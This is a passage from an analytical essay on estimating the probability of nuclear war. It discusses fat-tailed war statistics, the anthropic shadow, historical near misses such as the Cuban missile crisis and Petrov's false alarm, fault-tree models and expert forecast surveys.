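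This gave them their "shadow mean", the average death toll that the fitted curve implies when it includes wars larger than any on record. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, the average in the data was 17.7 million and the shadow mean was 36.9 million, or 2.08 times as high. With other thresholds, the ratio ranged from 1.85 to 2.88. The direction of the correction is more reliable than its size. Putting their published estimates of ξ and σ into their formula gives a shadow mean of only about 30 million, or 1.7 times the average in the data.

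The gap has the same cause as in the nuclear world. Most samples from a heavy-tailed distribution contain too few of the largest events, so the observed average is usually lower than the true average.

#### Waiting for the next large war

Cirillo and Taleb also found that conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and that gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. Sixty or seventy years without such a conflict is therefore no reason to think the risk has fallen. If these conflicts start at a constant rate of one per 93 years, the chance of none between 1945 and 2015 is about 47 percent.

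The figure of 93 years favours their case, however. It covers twenty centuries, and a war that killed 5 million in the first century would have killed one person in forty. It also depends on records that they admit are incomplete for earlier periods. With the rescaled data, the average wait is 35 years, and the chance of no such war in the 70 years to 2015 is about 13 percent. This makes the calm look more unusual, but it is still not strong evidence of a change. It is also debatable whether there was a calm at all, since some estimates put deaths in the Second Congo War of 1998–2003, mostly from disease and hunger, above 5 million.

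For the period since 1500, which has better records, Cirillo and Taleb found that large conflicts fit a constant yearly risk, as interstate wars do in Clauset's tests. In their later chapter, they compared the decline since 1945 with simulated histories and found it only 0.37 standard deviations from no trend. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb calls the apparent drop an optical illusion, natural after a very large event. Almost any series falls after its highest point, so a comparison that begins with the Second World War was bound to show a decline.

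These tests, like Clauset's, could easily miss a real change. Cirillo and Taleb partly accept this. They write that the data are neither for nor against a structural change, and the wording in the later chapter is "we cannot say". But they also conclude that humanity has been as violent as usual for the past 500 years, which is a claim that nothing changed, and their tests support only the more cautious statement.

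### Buckle and the great moderation

Cirillo and Taleb begin the later chapter with the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was steadily declining in Europe. He noted that his country had been at peace for nearly forty years before the fighting that had recently begun, and he wondered how much of that peace was due to moral feelings. His forecast held up fairly well for another five decades, but the century after he wrote was the most murderous in history.

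Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, spoke in 2004 of a "great moderation", an unusually long period of economic stability, and gave reasons for it. The idea was widely accepted until the financial crisis that began in 2007.

In both cases the explanation came before anyone had established that the risk had fallen. If a major war had a 2 percent chance of starting each year, forty years of peace would occur about 45 percent of the time, so the calm Buckle described may not have needed a moral explanation. But Cirillo and Taleb chose these examples because the calm ended badly, so the examples show that a confident explanation can be wrong, but not how often such explanations are wrong.

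### Pinker's reply

Steven Pinker, whose book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* is the main target of this criticism, had addressed the same disagreement with Taleb before the paper on 565 conflicts appeared. According to This View of Life (2012), Taleb posted a short critique called *The "Long Peace" is a Statistical Illusion*, and Pinker responded on his own website.

Pinker objects in *Fooled by Belligerence* that he never claimed in his book that major wars had become impossible. The book describes what happened after 1945 and devotes many pages to the heavy tail of war deaths and the danger of reading trends into random sequences. He adds that most of the book is about other kinds of violence, such as slavery, torture and murder, which do not follow the statistics of war.

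The more important part of the reply uses evidence other than the count of wars. Pinker argues that if the Long Peace were only luck, France and Germany would be as likely to fight today as in earlier centuries, which is hard to believe when developed states no longer plan wars against each other. He also cites shorter military service, lower military spending as a share of the economy and the near disappearance of territorial conquest. Some scholars had pointed out such changes more than three decades earlier, so the changes were not simply invented to explain a long streak of peace.

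A quiet record is weak evidence by itself, but knowledge of why states fight can add a great deal to it. We can conclude that France is unlikely to attack Germany without 331 years of data. This additional evidence is strongest for countries that have become allies and much weaker for nuclear-armed rivals. Some of it is also less convincing now that Russia has tried to conquer Ukrainian territory and has annexed parts of it.

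Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths, suggests another reason to look beyond wars. Different types of violence probably affect each other or have common causes, so a fall in one may be evidence about another. But a country with fewer murders may still have nuclear missiles, and Cirillo and Taleb reply in effect that these links make little difference to the total number of deaths, because a few enormous wars account for so many of them.

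Pinker and Taleb are close on the point that matters most here. Pinker accepts that war can become less likely while the worst imaginable war becomes more destructive. He concludes that it is meaningless to ask whether the world is safer overall, because it is safer in one sense and less safe in another. He also agrees with Taleb that no single number can summarise the expected damage of all future conflict.

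This conclusion is premature. Expected deaths are hard to estimate, but a government that decides how many nuclear weapons to keep is already trading the likelihood of war against its severity, whether or not it calculates either. Pinker more usefully warns of the opposite mistake, arguing that fear of unlikely catastrophes has been used to justify the invasion of Iraq and wasteful military budgets. If someone responds to every failed prediction of disaster by saying that one may still come, their claim can't be tested. The upper bound of 3.6 percent helps here because it shows that some pessimistic claims have already failed.

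### Whether past wars can describe a new weapon

In the later chapter, Cirillo and Taleb extend the fitted curve to wars larger than any in history. They calculate from the unscaled data that one conflict in a thousand would kill at least 801 million people. Their list has 504 conflicts between 1500 and 2015, or about one a year. These figures imply that a war on that scale has about a 0.1 percent chance of starting each year.

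This happens to equal the annual probability in the nuclear world, but it does not confirm that probability. The largest toll in the unscaled data is 73 million. The curve from there to 801 million is an extrapolation, and nearly all the wars used to fit it were fought without nuclear weapons.

The main difficulty, which Cirillo and Taleb describe themselves, is that people have only recently had the technology and connections to kill nearly everyone. A war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul, but it could not kill anyone in Australia. The method applies the limit of 7.2 billion to every war since AD 60, but the real limit was far lower for most of that time.

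Nuclear weapons could make the true risk of a very large war higher or lower than the curve for past wars implies. The risk could be higher because a nuclear war could reach its full size in a day, while the largest past wars escalated over months and years. Very large wars might then form a separate cluster in the distribution of war sizes, instead of becoming steadily rarer as size increases. The risk could be lower if deterrence keeps leaders out of any war that could escalate that far.

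We therefore cannot estimate the probability of a nuclear war from past wars. The 81 years since 1945 are too short a record, and the two thousand years before that had no nuclear weapons.

### The anthropic shadow

All these calculations treat the quiet record as an ordinary sample. But as Cirillo and Taleb observe, if a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1960, nobody would be alive to study the record. Some researchers think survivors therefore systematically underestimate the risk of such disasters.

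Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave this idea its name and a simple model. A catastrophe has a probability *P* of happening in some past period, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability *Q*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that people who are alive afterwards have such a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe, *P*, is 0.5 and the probability that humanity survives it, *Q*, is 0.1. People alive afterward would find a catastrophe in their past with a probability of 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give people no confidence about events that would certainly have killed everyone.

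Their main examples are natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago. They list nuclear war among the threats to human survival, but note that we can generally learn little from the distant past about dangers that people create. Others have applied the idea to the Cold War. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* compares the lack of a nuclear catastrophe so far with the fact that the universe is suited to life. Some philosophers explain that fact by saying that there may be many universes, and that observers can only find themselves in a suitable one. The paper argues that if this explanation works, the absence of nuclear catastrophe in this world is no evidence that the risk was low, because there may be many worlds that did not survive.

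#### Survival is also evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the bias Ćirković and colleagues describe disappears when people use all their evidence, because humanity's survival is itself evidence that the risk was low, and this exactly cancels the bias.

Suppose humanity has survived 11 periods with exactly one eruption, and that its chance of surviving an eruption, *Q*, is 0.1. Suppose also that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Given that humanity survived all 11 periods, a single eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Overall, the combination of one eruption and survival is about 72 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. *Q* doesn't affect this result,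 because it multiplies both probabilities equally.

Thomas also imagines an observer watching the Earth safely from Mars. Unlike people on Earth, the Martian could have seen the Earth destroyed. But both know the same history, so both should reach the same estimate. In Thomas's view, the estimate should depend on the evidence people have, not on whether they could have had different evidence.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* gives a Cold War example with two kinds of world, one where a cold war has a 99 percent chance of causing extinction and one where the chance is 10 percent. If the two are equally likely at first, people who survive a cold war should favour the safer kind by 90 to 1, because the chance of survival is 90 percent there and 1 percent in the other.

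That result holds under both main theories of how to reason about one's own existence. People using the self-sampling assumption reason as if they were a random observer from the universe that exists, while those using the self-indication assumption give extra weight to universes with more observers. Both assumptions give the same result here because every surviving world has the same population.

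The agreement does not fully hold in every setting. Suppose many inhabited planets face the same level of risk, and each has as many people before its cold war as after it. Under the self-sampling assumption, the odds then fall from 90 to 1 to about 48 to 1. They become even only if people compare themselves just with others who live after a cold war. That restriction is arbitrary, but no agreed theory rules it out. Thomas also acknowledges that part of the argument depends on disputed questions about how people should reason when they do not know who they are.

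#### Most nuclear wars would leave survivors

A simpler objection in the case of nuclear war, which does not depend on these theories, is that the shadow hides only events that leave nobody to remember them. Even under the worst famine estimates, a large nuclear war would leave more than a billion people alive, and a single bomb on a military base would leave almost everyone alive. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* credits Michael Vassar with the related point that, if nuclear wars were common, people should expect to find signs of past ones, because the survivors would rebuild.

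A rough calculation shows that the shadow may matter little. Let *Q* be the share of people who would survive a war. Using this share favors the shadow argument, since historians need only a few witnesses. If a war killed 2 billion of today's 8 billion people, *Q* would be 0.75. The correction is at most a factor of 1/*Q*, so the true risk would be at most a third higher than a survivor's estimate. The choice between Laplace's starting assumption and Jeffreys's changes the estimate by more than that.

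The 81 quiet years are therefore still modest evidence of a lower risk, and survivorship bias is a poor reason to dismiss them. It also doesn't hide near misses, because people survive a crisis that stops short of war, and some of those involved later describe how close it came.

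## Near misses and estimates of the chance of nuclear war

A near miss is an incident or crisis that could have led to the use of nuclear weapons but did not. The history of a near miss can show how close nuclear war came and what stopped it, while counts of deaths and peaceful years show only that it did not happen. Nobody can know, though, what would have happened if one person involved had decided differently.

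### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days. At first he and most of his advisers favoured bombing the sites and then invading, but he chose a naval blockade and announced it on 22 October. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

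The advisers who wanted to invade Cuba gave little thought to the possibility that Soviet troops there had nuclear weapons to use against the invaders. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman (2012), summarises what historians later found in Soviet records. The troops had twelve short-range Luna rockets with two-kiloton warheads and 36 nuclear-armed cruise missiles. Soviet leaders nearly authorised their commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, to use these weapons if the Americans landed. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, persuaded his colleagues to wait, and they sent an order forbidding any nuclear use. But Pliyev and several lower-ranking officers could almost certainly have fired the weapons without permission, because locks that prevent this did not become common until later.

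Pliyev had also ordered his air defences not to fire on American aircraft unless he approved. On 27 October his deputies could not reach him in the short time they had to hit a U-2 spy plane, so they shot it down on their own authority and killed the pilot. They wrongly believed that his photographs would help the Americans launch an air attack within a day or so. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, wanted to destroy the missile battery at dawn, but Kennedy decided to wait. The same day another U-2 pilot got lost on a flight from Alaska and entered Soviet airspace, where fighters tried to shoot him down. The State Department's intelligence chief feared that the Soviets would think the flight was a last check before a nuclear attack.

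Also on 27 October, American destroyers dropped small depth charges to signal a Soviet submarine to surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Washington had explained the signal to Moscow only after the crisis began, and Hellman suspects the explanation never reached the submarine's crew, who were keeping radio silence and thought they were under attack. The temperature on board had passed 120°F (49°C). By one account, the captain said a war might already have started and that he would attack even if the whole crew died. Hellman later wrote in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the captain reportedly ordered the crew to arm the torpedo. Other officers calmed him, and the submarine surfaced. The story comes from recollections that became public about forty years later, and other Soviet submariners dispute parts of it.

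Leaders failed to control their forces in all three incidents of 27 October. Pliyev's deputies broke a standing order, a pilot strayed where American leaders did not want him to go, and neither government could communicate with the submarine. But a few individuals showed restraint. Kennedy and Malinovsky held back partly because they feared nuclear war, as deterrence theory would predict. That fear does not explain what happened on the submarine, where the captain reportedly expected to die anyway.

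### Kennedy's odds and Bundy's

Soon after the crisis, Kennedy told his aide Theodore Sorensen that he had put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. Twenty-six years later, McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put it at up to one in 100. Scouras thinks either figure is defensible, depending on how much risk one sees in incidents like the one on the submarine. Neither man knew about the torpedo when he made his estimate, but Scouras points out that both could have imagined such dangers and allowed for them, so knowing about it might not have changed their answers. They may also have meant different things by war, since fighting between the superpowers could have begun without nuclear weapons.

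The peaceful outcome hardly helps to choose between Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates. Peace was 67 percent likely if the chance of war was one in three, Kennedy's lower figure, and 99 percent likely if it was one in 100, Bundy's figure. The outcome therefore favours Bundy's estimate by only about 1.5 to 1 over Kennedy's lower figure and 2 to 1 over his higher one.

### The false alarm of September 1983

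On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre south of Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

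The satellites failed, and so did the software meant to filter out false signals. The second set of sensors, the radars, worked, but radars can detect a missile only after it has risen above the horizon, which leaves less time to decide. Petrov also correctly judged that the warning was false. He had no power to launch anything, so a war would still have required his superiors to believe the warning and the country's leaders to order a strike. Because he stopped the false warning early, we can't tell from the incident what the leaders would have done if he had passed it on as real.

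Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, compare such incidents on the three-level scale used by NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. A warning from one type of sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference, where operators investigate it. If another type of sensor confirms the warning, officers hold a Threat Assessment Conference. The president is asked whether to launch only at the top level, a Missile Attack Conference. Barrett and colleagues put the 1983 alarm at roughly the middle level. They know of only one false alarm anywhere that reached the top level, in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket appeared on Russian radar as a possible American submarine missile. Russian leaders considered an immediate nuclear response and decided against it.

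### The American estimate of 2022

In the autumn of 2022, as Ukraine retook territory, American intelligence agencies reportedly estimated a 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if a particular condition were met, though accounts of that condition differ. According to Bunn, it was a Ukrainian counteroffensive that threatened Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward, who wrote that it was the encirclement of Russian troops in Kherson, a city north of Crimea.

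In either version, the overall chance of nuclear use was below 50 percent because the condition might never be met. If an encirclement had a one-in-five chance of happening, for example, that possibility would have added 10 percentage points to the overall risk. Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson that November before Ukraine could surround them, so events did not test Woodward's version of the estimate.

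The estimate apparently led the United States to warn Moscow about the consequences of using nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that fear of nuclear use was one reason the United States was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons. He said that even a rise in the probability from 5 to 15 percent was extremely serious. If the warnings worked, the fact that Russia did not use nuclear weapons does not mean that the estimate was too high.

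### Hellman's chain of events

Engineers estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by dividing it into steps, some of which have happened. Hellman's example is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner. None had crashed with passengers aboard until July 2000, when a tyre burst on a runway and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concorde tyres had long failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst who studied those failures could have seen the danger before the crash.

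Hellman's 2008 analysis of nuclear deterrence applied the same method to a single route to war, a new crisis over Cuba.

| Step | Basis for the estimate | Probability of the step | Annual probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | Three such events from 1960 to 2010 | 6% a year | 6% |
| It leads to a major crisis | One of the three did | 1 in 3 | 2% |
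| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | Views of people involved in 1962 | 10–50% | 0.2–1% |
| A full-scale nuclear war follows | Hellman's judgement | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% |

The three events were the arrival of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. The last line of the table implies a chance of full-scale war between 1.5 percent and about one in three over a 78-year lifetime. Designers of modern nuclear power plants aim for at most a one-in-a-million annual chance of a catastrophic failure, so in another summary Hellman compares the risk to living among 200 to 5,000 such plants.

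Hellman calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out Berlin, Korea, Ukraine and every other possible cause of war. But leaving out other causes gives a lower bound only if the estimates for Cuba are not too high. One major crisis in 50 years is weak evidence for a rate of 2 percent a year, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 11 percent.

The third step is even less certain. Hellman discounted Bundy's estimate of one in 100, and the similar confidence of another adviser, Douglas Dillon, because neither knew about the torpedoes or took proper account of battlefield nuclear weapons. Yet Hellman's range includes Kennedy's estimate, although Kennedy did not know about the torpedoes either. With Bundy's figure, the annual probability of nuclear use through a Cuban crisis falls to 0.02 percent, a tenth of Hellman's lowest estimate. For the submarine alone, Hellman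 suggests a probability of around 25 percent, since one of the two officers in the reported argument wanted to fire. That figure is a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but one disagreement is weak evidence of how often such arguments end in a launch.

Hellman's later chapter puts the overall risk at roughly 1 percent a year. In October 2022, *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) compared the risk before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, that means about 1.1 percent a year before the war and 17 percent a year during it. Even at 17 percent a year, the chance of four years without nuclear use would be about 48 percent, so the war's record so far does not refute even the higher estimate.

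### False alarms and inadvertent war

Barrett and colleagues estimated a narrower risk, that American or Russian leaders would launch missiles because they wrongly believed they were under attack. They call this inadvertent war. Their method uses a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In the simplest branch, a false alarm must reach the middle level of NORAD's scale, officers must pass it up to the top, and a leader must decide to launch. The annual rate of inadvertent war is

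x = Σ xᵢ · pᵢ₁ · pᵢ₂ · …,

where xᵢ is the yearly number of false alarms of type *i* and each *p* is the probability that one of the later safeguards fails.

The best data are for the first stage. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD recorded 999 warnings at the lowest level, six at the middle level and none at the highest. The causes of past false alarms include bad weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time.

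A crisis makes false alarms more dangerous because leaders already expect an attack. Barrett and colleagues assume that during a crisis, a warning from one type of sensor could reach the top level if operators fail to explain it in time. The chance that they fail is e^(−w/y), where *w* is the time available to decide and *y* is the average time operators need to resolve an alarm. If they needed two minutes on average, about one alarm in 3,000 would still be unresolved after 16 minutes, but about one in seven after four minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast could leave leaders almost no time to decide.

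There is hardly any data on the last stage. For safeguards that have never failed, Barrett and colleagues make the same starting assumption as Laplace. Only one top-level alarm is known, so Laplace's rule gives a one-in-three chance that a leader would launch at the next one. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method's weaknesses may be most obvious at this stage.

Their median estimate for inadvertent war is 0.9 percent a year, and their mean is 2 percent. The 90 percent range runs from 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 percent. These figures assume that false alarms are as common now as they were around 1980 and that Russia's system works much like the American one.

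The model is more useful for comparing policies, because many of its doubtful assumptions affect both of the estimates being compared. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall by about two-thirds. If each secretly lowered its alert level half the time, the risk would fall by about half.

Records of near misses are incomplete, and modelling cannot replace the missing data. The timeline of close calls published by Our World in Data comes largely from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who relied mostly on a 1981 Pentagon document about accidents with American weapons. A list built from such sources will contain more American incidents than Soviet, Chinese or Pakistani ones, even if one of those countries has had more. The American record also has gaps, since NORAD stopped publishing its false-alarm counts in the mid-1980s.

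### What experts and forecasters expect

In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked experts on proliferation and national security to estimate the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within ten years. The 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Only 18 people chose the most common range, 1 to 9 percent, and the median was 20 percent. The question included terrorism, and 79 percent of respondents thought terrorists were the more likely attackers. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the survey's design raised the answers.

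No such attack happened by 2015, so the people who answered 100 percent were wrong, but someone who answered 20 percent would have expected this outcome.

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts, 401 members of the American public and 41 "superforecasters", who had earlier proved unusually accurate at predicting political events. They asked for the probability that, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years.

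| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Median as an annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | About 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | About 0.05% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% | About 0.5% |

The superforecasters' past success is a reason to take their lower figure seriously, but most of the evidence for this kind of forecasting skill comes from predictions one to six months ahead. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, but they may have chosen the field because they were worried about the danger. The expert sample also included few people from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* describes a later article on the same survey, which repeats the medians for both groups.

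Suppose, as in the earlier break-even calculation, that nuclear weapons prevent two world wars a century. If a nuclear war would kill 400 million people, the break-even probability is 0.15 percent a year, so the experts' estimate of 0.25 percent is too high for deterrence to save lives on average. That estimate would not be too high if a nuclear war would kill 100 million. The superforecasters' 0.05 percent is too high only if the war would be much deadlier, killing 2 billion people, for example. The comparison is rough because the survey counted any nuclear catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people.

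In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment asked 36 forecasters and specialists about imaginary crises in 2029 that each began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate from each stage to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use and finally a nuclear attack on an American state. In one crisis with China, their estimates for the final stage differed by a factor of 10²⁰.

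Part of this spread comes from multiplying the chances of each step. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10 percent chance puts the final attack at one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1 percent puts it at one in 10 billion. The participants also disagreed about how escalation would happen. On average, each participant thought that if the final attack came, there was a 70 to 75 percent chance it would come by one particular route, but in every scenario the group named at least five different routes as the most likely. Hellman's chain and the model of Barrett and colleagues have the same weakness, since an error at any step carries through to the result.

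### Luck or working safeguards

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that complicated organisations will have accidents that nobody planned for, and that extra safeguards can themselves cause accidents. One of his examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm there sound as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

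Benoît Pelopidas, a French scholar of nuclear crises, argues that luck helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons and that governments tend to mistake that luck for control. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, similarly argues that treating the end of the Cuban crisis as a triumph of deterrence is overconfident.

Many of the people who gave Williams and colleagues low estimates thought that leaders are mostly rational and that safety mechanisms have improved. Scouras writes in *Framing the Questions* that mutual deterrence was robust during the Cold War and still appears to be. A defender of this view can say that an officer who questions a doubtful warning is one of the safeguards. Petrov's job was to judge whether the warning was real, and he judged correctly. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* gives arguments for and against treating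 the close calls of 1962 as evidence about how likely deterrence is to fail.

A simple example shows what evidence could help settle the dispute. Suppose three barriers stand between an incident and a nuclear launch. Each barrier stops 90 percent of the incidents that reach it if the system is robust, but only 50 percent if it is fragile.

| Where the incident stops | Chance if robust | Chance if fragile | What one such incident favours |
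|---|---|---|---|
| First barrier | 90% | 50% | Robust, by 1.8 to 1 |
| Second barrier | 9% | 25% | Fragile, by 2.8 to 1 |
| Third barrier | 0.9% | 12.5% | Fragile, by 14 to 1 |
| Nowhere; a launch follows | 0.1% | 12.5% | Fragile, by 125 to 1 |

Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be fragile or robust, then hears about one incident that only the third barrier stopped. They should now put the odds at 14 to 1 that the system is fragile. If they also learn of five other incidents that the first barrier stopped, the odds become about 1.4 to 1 that it is robust. Historians mostly write about the frightening incidents, so a collection of near misses will make almost any system look fragile unless it also includes the routine ones.

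NORAD's figures include the uneventful warnings as well as the serious ones. Of 999 warnings over seven years, 993 were stopped at the lowest level, which is strong evidence that the first American barrier worked well in that period. There is much less evidence about the later barriers, because only six warnings tested them. The figures also come from years without a crisis like the one in 1962.

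The example also assumes that the barriers fail independently. Bunn, citing Sagan, notes that accidents are more likely to happen, and to escalate, during a crisis. Suppose the barriers work as well as the example assumes in normal times, but one incident in 50 happens during a crisis, when each barrier stops only half of the incidents that reach it. The chance that an incident leads to a launch then rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 290, and nearly three-quarters of that risk comes from crises. A country could therefore handle hundreds of peacetime alarms perfectly and still be in serious danger.

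To tell luck from robustness, researchers would therefore need complete records of minor incidents from several countries, especially during crises, and evidence of whether other people in the same position would have acted the same way. Hellman suggests declassifying more war games, which put many people through similar decisions. In 2018, General John Hyten, who then commanded American nuclear forces, described a game that ended in global nuclear war. But players do not face death, so they may escalate more readily than real leaders would.

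Near misses can also change the risk researchers want to measure. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a hotline so their leaders could communicate quickly in a crisis. Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters how an accidental nuclear explosion before 2030 would change their forecasts of a catastrophe by 2045. About half of the experts and 60 percent of the superforecasters said they would raise their forecasts, but roughly 15 percent of participants said they would lower them, because the shock might lead governments to be more careful.

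## How danger can grow during a long calm, and the comparison with AI

If the annual probability of nuclear war were always 0.7 percent, the eighty-second quiet year would be as dangerous as the first, though people might feel safer as the calm went on. A danger can also grow during a calm if people drop precautions, build deadlier weapons or let treaties lapse.

A long calm is little help in telling a steady danger from a growing one. Suppose the yearly risk was either a constant 0.7 percent, or began at 0.1 percent and grew by a twenty-fifth each year. Eighty-one quiet years would be about 56 percent likely in both cases, but the risk for the next year would be 0.7 percent in the first case and 2.4 percent in the second. To find out whether the risk has been growing, one has to look at what changed during the calm.

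### Success, memory and delayed costs

After 24 successful space shuttle flights, the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but managers had taken each safe return as a sign that the damage was tolerable. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) uses the disaster to illustrate how people treat a long period without accidents as evidence that what they are doing is safe.

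Richard Feynman, a physicist who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 79 percent chance that the first 24 flights would all be safe, so those flights were almost no evidence for the managers' estimate. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Past success also increased the risk, because it encouraged managers to launch on an exceptionally cold morning after engineers had warned that cold would stiffen the seals.

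The evidence of such complacency about nuclear weapons is mixed. Governments learned from some close calls, as the hotline of 1963 shows. But Rendall points out that they have still not taken their arsenals off alert, and that the sense of emergency common in the first decades after Hiroshima has faded.

Few people now remember 1945. In a 2019 survey that Rendall cites, about a quarter of young Russians could not name a single use of the bomb. Yet most people still believe in the danger. Americans surveyed in 2018 put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at nearly 50 percent. In three Russian surveys between 2015 and 2018, at least three-quarters of respondents said a nuclear war with NATO would lead to human extinction.

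Many Americans have seen nuclear war as less urgent than economic problems. In the 1980s, researchers asked Americans why they had not chosen nuclear war as the most important danger facing the country. The most common answer was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now. In mid-2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Americans again put inflation first.

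People also find it hard to grasp the size of a catastrophe. In one experiment, participants judged a war to be only twice as large when it killed eight times as many people. If the same rule held at every scale, a war that killed 2 billion people would seem about four times as large as one that killed 30 million, though it would kill about 67 times as many people.

Rendall's most original argument is that nuclear deterrence is a front-loaded good, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's term for things like fossil fuels that benefit people now and leave most of the harm to later generations. Countries with nuclear weapons immediately gain higher status and perhaps fight fewer conventional wars. If deterrence ends in nuclear war, that will probably happen after the people who chose the policy have died.

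The term fits deterrence only partly. If the risk is the same every year, each generation bears a share of the danger as well as the benefit. The harm is delayed only to the extent that a nuclear war would hurt people who are not yet born. If the risk of war is about 0.05 percent a year, as the superforecasters estimated, and a war would kill 400 million people, the expected deaths are 200,000 a year. That is fewer than the 600,000 lives a year that deterrence was earlier assumed to save, so the living benefit on balance. Deterrence would do more harm than good overall if the war would also lead to the loss of more than 800 million lives in later generations.

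Individual leaders have even less reason to act. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.05 percent a year, the chance during a four-year term is 0.2 percent. A leader who halved that risk would have no visible result to point to.

Rendall concludes that nuclear war is nearly certain in the long run if nothing is done. That is true if the annual probability never falls below some fixed level above zero, but it can be false if the probability keeps falling. If it started at 1 percent and fell by a twentieth every year, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18 percent. Rendall allows for something like this, and wants governments to push the risk low enough to get through the next few centuries.

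### Whether the nuclear danger has grown

The world's nuclear arsenals shrank for most of the past forty years, from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimate that there were 12,187 in January 2026. The deepest cuts in history came during the Long Peace, so arsenals do not have to grow during a calm. The cuts also followed a decade of intense public fear. Rendall thinks Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who began them with the United States, acted partly out of economic need and partly out of deep concern about nuclear war.

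The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025, to 9,745, and the number deployed on missiles and at aircraft bases rose by about 100, to 4,012. Kristensen and Korda attribute the increase in deployed warheads mainly to new information about Russian forces and to new Chinese and Indian deployments. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert. The largest war for which Xia and colleagues estimated a famine would use fewer than half of the available warheads, so the cuts have not removed the possibility of a global catastrophe.

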